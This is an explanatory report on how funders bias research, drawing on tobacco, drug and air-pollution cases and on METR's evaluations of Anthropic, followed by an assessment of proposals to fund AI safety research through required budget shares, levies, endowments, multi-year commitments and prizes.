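A team that has a model for five days must skip slow experiments, and a result that arrives a week after a release can't stop it. The payer may have a right to review the paper before publication, remove parts of it or delay it. When the grant ends, the team needs another, and this affects all the earlier decisions because researchers who expect to reapply can guess which questions would hurt their chances.

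Orders from payers usually leave a record. *The Grey Hoodie Project* (Abdalla and Abdalla, 2020), which compares how technology and tobacco companies fund universities, cites leaked documents in which Google told its own scientists to "strike a positive tone" in their research. But if the university team censors itself by dropping the hospital test before writing a proposal, it leaves no email or contract for a journalist to find. The number of known orders is therefore a poor guide to payers' influence.

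Bias in results is also easier to detect than bias in what gets studied. If ten teams test the same model and the company-funded teams find fewer faults, anyone can see this by comparing their reports. But if no funder pays for a study of whether to build the model at all, readers will get a misleading picture even if every published paper is accurate. In 2018, Alice Fabbri and colleagues reviewed 36 studies of this second kind of bias, mostly from medicine, nutrition and tobacco. They found that companies tended to favour research on things they could sell, and that some industries had planned, according to internal documents, to steer whole fields towards topics that helped them in court or with regulators.

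### Drug trials and reviews of passive smoking

The best measurements of bias in results come from a review for Cochrane, a network that assesses medical evidence. *Industry sponsorship and research outcome* (Lundh, Lexchin and colleagues, 2017) gathered 75 papers that compared drug and medical device studies paid for by the manufacturer with studies that had other sponsors. The manufacturers' studies were 27% more likely to find that the product worked. If 50 out of 100 studies with other sponsors favoured a product, about 64 out of 100 manufacturers' studies would.

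Manufacturers' studies also had favourable conclusions 34% more often than other studies did. Their conclusions matched their results less often, although only six papers had measured this.

Some of the difference may not be bias, since manufacturers probably spend most on the products they expect to work. Lundh and colleagues found that the usual measures of trial quality, such as whether patients knew which treatment they were getting, did not explain it. A company can bias even a careful trial by comparing its drug with too small a dose of a rival's. Lisa Bero, one of the reviewers, warned in the University of Sydney's *Industry funding biases drug study findings* (2017) that researchers had no validated way to detect such subtle biases.

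In 1998, Deborah Barnes and Bero found a much larger difference among 106 review articles on whether passive smoking harms health. The reviews summarised existing evidence, so their authors could all draw on much the same studies. Of the 31 reviews by authors with ties to the tobacco industry, 29 concluded that passive smoking was not harmful, compared with 10 of the other 75.

The industry's authors were about seven times more likely than the others to reach that conclusion (94% against 13%). A BMJ news report, *Links to Tobacco Industry Influences Review Conclusions*, described them as 88 times more likely, but that figure compares odds (29 to 2 against 10 to 65), adjusted for differences such as the quality of the articles.

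The industry may have hired people who already doubted the danger, rather than changing anyone's mind. Either way, it added many reassuring reviews to the literature. Readers could rarely have noticed the pattern, because about three-quarters of the articles did not disclose who paid for them.

### The tobacco industry's research council

The tobacco companies also paid for a great deal of ordinary science. In 1954, after press reports that smoking caused lung cancer, they placed a full-page advertisement in more than 400 American newspapers, promising to put people's health above every other consideration. They set up a committee, later called the Council for Tobacco Research, to fund independent research.

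The council looked independent because distinguished scientists advised it and its grants went to universities and medical schools. By 1986 it claimed to have spent more than $130 million on research that led to nearly 2,600 scientific papers.

Most of the money went to research unrelated to the health effects of tobacco, such as the basic science of cancer. According to Abdalla and Abdalla, who draw on histories based on the industry's internal documents, lawyers usually chose the projects. They rejected proposals that acknowledged that smoking was dangerous or nicotine addictive. They also looked for research that might link lung cancer to other causes, such as keeping birds as pets.

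The companies then used the grants as evidence of good character. At a trial in Mississippi in 1990, jurors saw a list of the universities and medical schools that the council had supported. Lawsuits eventually made the internal documents public, and the companies had to close the council under settlements in 1998.

Many of the 2,600 papers were probably sound, so checking them one by one would have revealed little. The bias lay mainly in the council's choice of questions to fund. No lawsuit has produced comparable documents about AI companies. Abdalla and Abdalla argue that company money can distort research even when nobody intends it to, and they do not claim that AI companies set out to mislead anyone.

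### The Health Effects Institute

American vehicle makers and the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) set up the Health Effects Institute together in 1980. The EPA limits exhaust pollution and the vehicle makers bear much of the cost, so each side had reason to distrust the other's studies. Each normally pays half of the institute's core budget.

The sponsors can suggest topics and comment on the institute's research plan, but a committee of outside scientists selects the projects from competing proposals and supervises the work. A second committee, which had no part in the selection, reviews each final report and writes a commentary on its strengths and weaknesses. The institute publishes the report and the commentary together, regardless of which sponsor the findings favor.

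A dispute over air pollution research tested these rules in the late 1990s. A Harvard study of about 8,000 adults in six American cities had found death rates 26% higher in the most polluted city than in the least. An American Cancer Society study of more than 500,000 adults had found a difference of 17%. The EPA relied heavily on both studies when it set strict limits on fine particles in 1997. Industry groups and members of Congress demanded the raw data, but the Harvard researchers had promised their participants confidentiality.

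The institute arranged for an independent team, led by Daniel Krewski of the University of Ottawa, to examine the confidential data. The team checked samples of the original records, repeated the calculations and then tried other statistical methods. In 2000 it reported differences of 28% and 18%, almost the same as the original results. It also found a weaker effect among people with more education, and signs that another pollutant, sulphur dioxide, might account for part of the effect in the larger study.

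The findings supported stricter limits, even though half the institute's core money came from companies that would have to help pay for them. This is good evidence that the rules worked in this case, but one case can't show how often they work. The reanalysis didn't end the political dispute, and arguments about access to the raw data continued for another two decades.

### Technology money among computer scientists

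The most detailed count of university AI researchers' ties to companies covers 267 computer science professors at MIT, Stanford, Berkeley and the University of Toronto. Abdalla and Abdalla searched the professors' websites and CVs for grants or awards from 14 large technology companies, including Google, Microsoft and OpenAI. Of the 149 professors whose funding they could determine, 77 (52%) had received such money at some point.

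The share for all 267 professors could be from 29%, if none of the other 118 had received company money, to 73%, if all of them had. When the count included past jobs and support during graduate study, 84% of the professors for whom there was enough information (125 of 148) had some financial tie.

Professors who had written about the ethics of AI had slightly more of these ties. Of the 33 whose funding was known, 32 had a tie of some kind, and 19 (58%) had received company money directly. In the same study, 48 of the 83 professors who worked on AI and whose funding was known had received company money directly, which is also 58%. Companies therefore seem to have been funding AI researchers in general, rather than courting their critics in particular.

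These figures measure exposure to company money, but Abdalla and Abdalla did not test whether professors with company ties reached different conclusions. Their data also stop in 2020, and the four universities are among the richest and best connected in the field.

No study seems to have compared the findings of AI safety research by funder, as Lundh and colleagues did for drugs. Such a study would be hard to do, because the reports done with companies and those done without them can cover different models. METR's *How we recommend assessing risks of loss of control* lists 15 reports in which METR, the non-profit evaluator, tested particular models. Twelve were done in partnership with American companies such as OpenAI and Anthropic and covered those companies' models, while the three that involved no company all covered open-weight models from the Chinese developers DeepSeek and Qwen. Any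 difference between the two groups might come from the models, so it would be weak evidence of whether working with a company makes a report less critical.

### METR refuses the money but needs the models

METR relies on donations and has not accepted funding from AI companies. It also refuses donations made or directed by employees of the leading AI companies. The rule does not mention investors, though, and METR receives money through the Survival and Flourishing Fund, whose main donor was an early investor in Anthropic.

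METR can afford to refuse company money. According to METR's *Updates*, it raised about $71 million in commitments in the six months to August 2026. METR could look for another donor if one left, but only Anthropic can provide Anthropic's unreleased models and internal records. METR also accepts a significant amount of free model use from the companies it evaluates.

METR's assessment of the pace of research at Anthropic shows what this dependence can involve, because the company removed most of the key evidence from the report. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that the equivalent of about two and a half full-time staff worked at the company for eleven weeks, conducting about 15 interviews and examining internal data. Anthropic could remove any non-public information, and what it took out included estimates of progress in algorithms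 and details of what was slowing the research.

METR was free to publish its main conclusions about risk, and to disclose that Anthropic had removed material and whether its findings depended on it. Readers therefore know roughly what is missing. But METR acknowledges that much of the missing evidence had several plausible interpretations, which readers can't weigh for themselves.

Anthropic also influenced which questions METR could answer. Partway through the work, it dropped a planned check of how it divided its computing power between safety and making models more capable. METR had not yet reached a conclusion, so its report doesn't confirm Anthropic's estimate that safety took about 6% of research computing power in July.

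Even so, METR has criticised Anthropic publicly. In May, METR (2026) wrote that one of the company's risk reports did not adequately support its conclusion, partly because it drew too much from a small staff survey. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the catastrophic risk from the company's July models was low, but considered it plausible that the models had already crossed an early warning threshold.

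*Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) describes a gap between two versions of that second report. The public version put the speed-up from AI at "not yet" a factor of two. The private version gave a central estimate just below two and described a higher true figure as plausible. METR calculated 1.97 from one of the company's indicators and suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative. Outsiders who saw only the public version wouldn't have known how close the estimate was to two.

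The criticism in May did not stop Anthropic from giving METR employee-like access in the autumn. This counts against the simplest version of the capture argument, in which a company punishes every unwelcome finding. But METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, which covers a pilot with Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, acknowledges that METR's need for good relations with the companies shaped the process. Companies could withdraw quietly, and METR set a high bar for contesting redactions and left out some unflattering claims. Evaluators rarely document their self-censorship, and others may censor themselves without disclosing it.

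Researchers can also depend on the companies they study for future jobs. Bot Mutiny reports that one member of the METR team that assessed Anthropic had discussed a job there and declined an offer. METR disclosed this and had the person's work reviewed by a colleague without that conflict.

Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) lists independence as a requirement. Evaluators should not own shares in the company or depend on it financially or operationally. METR nearly meets the financial condition, but no evaluator can fully meet the operational one while the company controls access to the models and records.

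### The same standard for governments and donors

Lundh and colleagues compared manufacturers with all other sponsors, including governments and charities, so their review can't show whether public or charitable money introduces its own bias. There is much less measured evidence on this, but governments and donors can influence research at the same stages as companies.

Governments choose research questions when they set a budget's purpose or rename an institute, and they can restrict publication by requiring official approval. They also have an interest in some results. The EPA, for instance, had reason to hope that Krewski's team would uphold the studies behind its new limits. The EPA and vehicle makers could each have doubted a reanalysis funded only by the other, because the funder had an interest in the result.

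Companies may also try to influence public funding. Abdalla and Abdalla describe how two tobacco companies worked with politicians to add language to a federal spending bill that would forbid funding for Stanton Glantz, a scientist who opposed the industry. A researcher who took no tobacco money could still have lost a grant because of these companies.

Donors rarely need to give orders because they can choose people who already agree with them. Many of METR's supporters worry about losing control of AI, and METR treats this as a serious possibility in its mission statement. An evaluator in that position might hesitate to publish a reassuring result, just as one that depends on a company might hesitate to publish an alarming one. METR did agree that catastrophic risk from Anthropic's July models was low, which is some evidence against such hesitation, but it is only one finding.

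METR also receives money from Britain's AISI, and a contract with the EU's AI Office provides a small part of its income. This gives it some reason to be tactful about both, although there is no sign that either has interfered with its findings.

Google questioned research by the Campaign for Accountability, a critic of the company, on the grounds that Oracle, a rival with an interest in harming Google, had funded the group. That was a fair reason to examine the research more closely, but it did not show that the findings were wrong. The same goes for a study that Google, a government or a foundation pays for.

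### Safeguards with some evidence behind them

Nobody seems to have tested funding rules in a controlled experiment, so the evidence for safeguards comes from individual cases and from comparisons between studies.

Having several payers helps most when their interests conflict. The Health Effects Institute's two sides wanted different answers. The tobacco council also had several payers, but they all sold cigarettes, so adding another tobacco company would have made no difference. The Alignment Project's 16 backers fall somewhere between these cases. Its charities and governments don't sell AI, but AISI needs the cooperation of the companies whose models it tests.

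Letting outsiders choose projects can stop a payer from rejecting those it finds awkward, if the outsiders make the final decision. Scientists advised the tobacco council, but lawyers often controlled the money. At the Health Effects Institute, the scientists choose the projects. The Alignment Project let funders apply their own criteria before the final decisions. Even a fully independent committee can choose only from the proposals it receives, so whoever writes the call for proposals still has considerable influence.

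A guaranteed right to publish protects results after a study has started. The Health Effects Institute had promised to release every report, so neither sponsor could suppress the reanalysis. METR's right to reveal that a company has removed evidence is weaker, but still useful. Cotra (2026), who works at METR but writes in a personal capacity, argues in *Evidence about risk should be transparent* that evaluators should publish as much of their evidence as possible, not just a verdict. If readers can see the evidence and methods, they can judge the evaluator too, which makes it harder for a company to get away with hiring a friendly one.

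Some evidence is too sensitive to publish because it might help an attacker or a rival developer. The reanalysis of the pollution studies suggests a partial solution. A second independent team could examine the material that Anthropic removed from METR's report and say publicly whether it supports the report's conclusions. Readers would then have less need to trust METR, but they would have to trust the second team, and Anthropic would have to give that team access to the material.

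Disclosure lets researchers look for bias. Barnes and Bero could compare reviews only because they knew which authors had ties to the industry, and Abdalla and Abdalla could not classify 118 professors because the professors' websites had too little information. But readers can't tell from a funding statement how far to adjust a result, or which studies nobody proposed. Someone who relies on access but takes no money may also have nothing to declare under an ordinary funding rule.

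The strongest evidence for access required by law comes from drug regulation. American companies must give the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) their trial results when they seek approval for a drug. In 2008 Erick Turner and colleagues used the agency's reviews to trace 74 trials of antidepressants. The FDA had judged 38 of them positive, and the companies or their researchers had published 37 of those. Of the other 36 trials, 22 were never published in a journal and 11 were published in a way that made the results look positive. A doctor who read only the journals would have thought that 94% of the trials had succeeded, but the FDA had judged only 51% positive.

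Turner and colleagues could do this because the law had required companies to submit their unflattering trials to the FDA, and outsiders could read the agency's reviews. The EU's AI Act provides only part of this access. The European Commission can demand documents and access to a model for enforcement, but it must protect trade secrets. The university team that wanted to run the hospital test would have no right of its own to access the model. Unless the Commission appointed its members as experts, the team would have to ask the company for access or use an open-weight model.

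## Proposals to guarantee the money

Legislatures, donors and company managers can stop paying for safety research when their priorities change. Proposals to prevent this would reserve a minimum share of research budgets for safety, charge AI companies a levy, build an endowment, or commit a funder to pay for several years or for a specified result.

### A third of research spending

In October 2023, scientists from China and the West met near Oxford for the first International Dialogue on AI Safety (IDAIS). In their statement, which appears in CHAI's *Prominent AI Scientists from China and the West Propose Joint Strategy* (2023), they asked leading developers to commit to spending at least "one third of their AI R&D" on safety. They also asked governments to fund academic and non-profit research on safety and governance "in at least the same proportion".

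Bengio, Hinton and colleagues made a similar request in *Managing extreme AI risks amid rapid progress* (2023), which *Science* published in May 2024. They asked big technology companies and public funders to spend "at least one-third of their AI R&D budget" on a list of research problems and on "ensuring AI safety and ethical use". They described this share as comparable to spending on AI capabilities, but didn't explain why it should be a third.

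Either version would require a large increase. Anthropic estimated that safety took about 6% of its research computing power during eight days in July 2026, so it would need more than five times that share to reach a third. The US National Science Foundation invests $700 million a year in AI, and a third of that would be $233 million. The foundation's safety programme paid out about $10 million a year.

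Companies could meet much of the target by relabelling product work. The list by Bengio and colleagues includes honesty, robustness, interpretability, bias, tests for dangerous abilities and defences against misuse, and customers already pay for some of these. A company that spends $180 million of a $3 billion research budget on safety would need another $820 million to reach a third. If it reclassified $500 million of existing work on hallucinations, content filters and cybersecurity, it would need only $320 million more. Relabelling would be even easier under the Chinese version of the IDAIS statement, because its word for safety, *anquan*, also means security.

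A Chinese tax rule shows how common it might be for companies to relabel other expenses as research. Companies that spend more than a set share of their sales on research can qualify for a corporate tax rate of 15% instead of 25%. Zhao Chen and colleagues estimated in 2021 that relabelled expenses made up about 24% of the research spending reported under the scheme. The rule also increased real research, so a minimum share can work even if companies cheat somewhat. A stricter rule for AI safety could count only research that a company publishes or pays outsiders to do.

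A fixed yearly share may also be the wrong design. *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute* (2026) models a company that divides its computing power between customers, safety and other research during a period of rapid AI progress. One plan took the computing power for safety from customers, mostly early in the period, and reduced their service by 11.5%. It did almost as well as the best tested plan that could also take computing power from other research. The model assumes that the danger ends with the period and that safety progress depends on the share of computing power, not the amount, so it can't establish what the share should be. But the result suggests that a rule covering only research budgets would leave out a possible source of computing power for safety, the chips that serve customers.

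Chinese experts have discussed lower minimums. Concordia AI's spring 2024 report listed three people who suggested that companies devote a minimum of 10% to 20% of staff or funding to safety: the investor Kai-Fu Lee, Ya-Qin Zhang of Tsinghua University, and Zhang Hongjiang, the founding chairman of the Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence. An Ant Group executive had already claimed that nearly 20% of the company's technical staff for large models worked on ethics, a figure outsiders couldn't verify.

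China probably has the easiest legal route to a required share, since it already ties tax rates to research spending. A model AI law by scholars at the Chinese Academy of Social Sciences suggests tax credits for safety work, but it is only an expert draft. Zhang, who helped convene the IDAIS meetings, said in *Scientists Call for Global AI Safety Preparedness to Avert Catastrophic Risks* (2024) that governments, including China's, had drawn on IDAIS statements when making policy. However, none of the four systems has adopted a required share. The United States, Britain and the EU would each need new legislation, and the AI laws they have passed or debated mostly concern testing and disclosure.

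### A levy on revenue

A levy would require each large AI company to pay a small percentage of its revenue to an independent body, which would choose the research to fund. A company couldn't meet this requirement by relabelling its other work as safety research, because the money would leave the company.

Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic’s growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter*, reports that Anthropic's revenue was $17 billion in the third quarter of 2026. A 0.1% levy on that revenue would have raised $17 million. Four such quarters would raise $68 million, compared with CAISI's allocation of $10 million for a year.

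The levy would have to apply to revenue rather than profit, because Anthropic still made a net loss that quarter (ABC News, *Anthropic posts $17B quarterly revenue but losses continue in fresh IPO filing*, 2026). OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI pay no federal corporate income tax because they aren't profitable (Ramzanali, *34 Ways to Tax AI*, 2026).

New York has come closest to a levy on AI developers to fund safety research. Under its RAISE Act, as amended in March 2026, developers of the largest models must share the costs of a new state oversight office from January 2027 if their revenue is at least $500 million. But the text published by the New York State Senate limits the charge to the cost of administering the law, so the money won't fund a research programme.

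The charge may not last long. The law firm DWT warns in *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026) that the New York law could be a prime target for the Trump administration, which has ordered federal agencies to challenge state AI laws. Stan (2026) reports in *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* that Senate negotiators were working in September on a federal bill that would override such laws.

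Taxing AI is fairly popular in the United States. Ramzanali cites a poll in which 64% of voters in battleground states supported new taxes on AI and big technology companies. But politicians mostly want the money for things other than safety research. According to *A new bill would tax AI tokens to fund jobs* (Osmonbekov, 2026), a House bill would tax tokens, the small pieces of text that AI models process, and spend the proceeds on housing, infrastructure, child care and elder care. *Anthropic CEO Floats Tax on AI firms to Fund Universal Income* (Hogg, 2026) reports that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, has suggested taxing AI companies to pay for a basic income. Safety research would compete with causes that matter more directly to most voters.

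Britain has a better precedent in its levy on gambling companies. Since April 2025, licensed companies have had to pay between 0.1% and 1.1% of what they keep after paying out winnings. A fifth of the proceeds goes to research through UKRI. Before the levy, companies contributed voluntarily and could choose which organisations received the money. Parliament would need to pass a new law to impose a similar levy on AI companies, and ministers trying to attract AI investment might not want to propose one.

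The EU already charges large online platforms for the cost of supervising them, but it caps the fee at 0.05% of worldwide profit, so a company that makes a loss pays nothing. In September 2025 an EU court annulled the fees charged to Meta and TikTok because the Commission had set out the method for calculating them in the wrong kind of legal act. An EU tax to fund research would normally need every member state's agreement. China could impose a levy fairly easily, but the body that spent the money would probably answer to the state.

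### What drug companies' fees did to the regulator

American drug companies have paid fees to their regulator, the FDA, since 1992. A company that applies to sell a new drug now pays more than $4 million, whether or not the FDA approves it. In return, the FDA agreed to targets for how quickly it reviews applications.

The fees let the FDA hire more reviewers, and the median time to approve a standard new drug fell from about 27 months in 1993 to 14 months in 2001. Congress's auditors found that the share of new drugs later withdrawn for safety reasons rose only slightly, from 3.1% in the eight years before the fees to 3.5% in the eight years after. But in 2008 Daniel Carpenter and colleagues reported that drugs approved just before a deadline were more likely to have safety problems later. The FDA disputed their analysis.

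The FDA also came to depend on the fees, which now cover about two-thirds of its spending on human drugs. Congress has to renew them every five years, and before each renewal the FDA negotiates its targets with the industry. Companies paid the fees to get faster approvals, and for the first ten years the law let the FDA spend them on reviewing new drugs but not on monitoring drugs already on sale.

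A research levy could avoid some of this. A body that only funds research has no approvals to speed up, and a law could set the rate permanently so that companies had no renewal to bargain over. The body would still gain a little from the industry's growth. If one of its studies delayed a model and cost the developer $1 billion in sales, the body would lose $1 million from a 0.1% levy, far less than a charity that holds the developer's shares stands to lose.

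### An endowment

An endowment is a sum that a charity or public body invests so that it can spend the returns. At a yearly draw of 4%, a $250 million endowment would provide $10 million a year indefinitely, matching CAISI's budget. Matching AISI's £66 million a year would take £1.65 billion.

The 4% draw is sustainable if the investments earn about 4% a year above inflation. If they earned only 2% above inflation and the body kept drawing 4% of what was left, its yearly spending would lose about a third of its purchasing power over 20 years.

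An endowment outlasts budgets because nobody has to vote for it again, and a donor who changes their mind can't take the money back. But the trustees can gradually change what it pays for. In 1998 the British government set up Nesta with about £250 million of lottery money to support talented people in science, technology and the arts. Nesta has survived every change of government since and is an independent charity today, but it now concentrates on young children's development, healthier lives and cutting carbon emissions from homes.

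The EU has a research endowment that began with a levy. The European Coal and Steel Community, one of the EU's forerunners, charged coal and steel producers a levy and used some of the proceeds for research. When the Community's treaty expired in 2002, its remaining assets went into a fund for coal and steel research, which now pays out about €111 million a year. In 2021 the EU changed the rules so that the fund would support cleaner steelmaking and help coal regions move away from coal. The change was probably sensible, but it took the fund a long way from its original purpose.

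AI safety funding could drift from its purpose faster than coal research funding did. Training from human feedback went from a safety project to a standard part of a product within five years. If the trustees kept funding the topics that counted as safety when the endowment began, they could pay for work that companies would do anyway. They could review the topics every few years and drop those that companies now fund, but the discretion to do that could also let them move money away from safety research.

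A more serious problem is that endowments pay out slowly. A $250 million endowment spends only about $50 million in its first five years, which is a poor choice if the greatest danger comes in those years. If the same money were instead spent over ten years, with returns of 4% above inflation, it could provide about $31 million a year in today's money.

Private donors in the United States are best placed to create such an endowment. The $250 million is about a quarter of what Coefficient Giving expected to commit to AI in 2026, and about a third of 1% of the value of Anthropic's Public Benefit Fund in late November. Governments in Britain and the EU could also legally create one, but a minister would have to hand over a large sum at once and lose control of it. In China, donors can set up foundations under the Charity Law, though these would be less free to fund work that criticised official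 policy.

Senator Bernie Sanders introduced a much larger proposal in June 2026. Under his bill, the largest AI companies would hand over half of their stock as a single tax payment, and a sovereign wealth fund would hold the shares, according to PYMNTS's *Senate Bill Would Require AI Firms to Yield Half Ownership to Public* (2026). The government would then own a half share in the companies whose models CAISI tests, so it would lose heavily from any finding that hurt their share prices.

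### Promises that run for several years

A government can also promise money for longer than a year without giving up control of it. In June 2026 the House Science Committee advanced a bill by Representative Jay Obernolte to put CAISI into law and authorise its funding, according to Roll Call's *Federal AI security center measure advanced by House Science* (2026). This would make CAISI harder to abolish. But an authorisation only permits spending, so CAISI would still need an appropriation each year. The full House and the Senate would also have to pass the bill.

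Congress can take back money it has approved in advance. It used to approve federal funding for public broadcasters two years ahead, to protect them from political pressure. In July 2025 it took back $1.1 billion it had approved for the next two years, and the corporation that distributed the money shut down. Researchers are safer if the government commits the whole sum at the start of a grant.

Britain and the EU plan further ahead. Labour's 2024 manifesto promised ten-year budgets for key research institutions, and AISI would be an obvious candidate for one. In July 2025 the European Commission proposed €175 billion for Horizon Europe from 2028 to 2034. The member states must agree unanimously on the EU's overall budget, and officials would later decide how much of the research money went to AI safety. China's ministries can also support a programme for many years, as they have with explainable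 AI, provided the leadership's priorities don't change.

A long commitment can tie money to an outdated idea. ARIA dropped an £18 million plan because AI had advanced so much in a year. Governments can reduce this risk by promising money to an institution and letting its researchers change projects.

### Paying for results

Bengio and colleagues also suggested prizes and advance market commitments. An advance market commitment is a promise to buy something that doesn't exist yet if it meets an agreed standard. In 2009, governments and the Gates Foundation pledged $1.5 billion in this way for pneumonia vaccines for poor countries. For AI safety, a government could promise $20 million for a method that detects deception in unfamiliar models, if an independent laboratory confirms the result and the winner publishes the method.

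Governments already use prizes and advance market commitments for AI. DARPA's AI Cyber Challenge ended in August 2025 with a $4 million first prize for an AI system that finds and repairs software flaws, and the finalists released their systems as open source. In November 2025 the British government announced an advance market commitment of up to £100 million for AI chips from British start-ups. China's national AI programme plans to have several teams compete on its one safety task. The EU can offer prizes through Horizon Europe. All four jurisdictions therefore have the legal means, and prizes are politically easier than levies because the government pays nothing unless someone succeeds.

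Researchers competing for a prize have to fund their own attempts. A team that spends $3 million for a 10% chance of winning $20 million loses $1 million on average. An AI company can take that risk, but a university may be unable to. Smaller payments for partial progress would reduce the risk.

Prizes also require the funder to describe success in advance. The funder can do this for a tool that finds software flaws, but it is much harder for a theory of how future systems might fail. A team that spent three years showing that a popular alignment method can't work would win nothing unless the funder had already offered a prize for that result.
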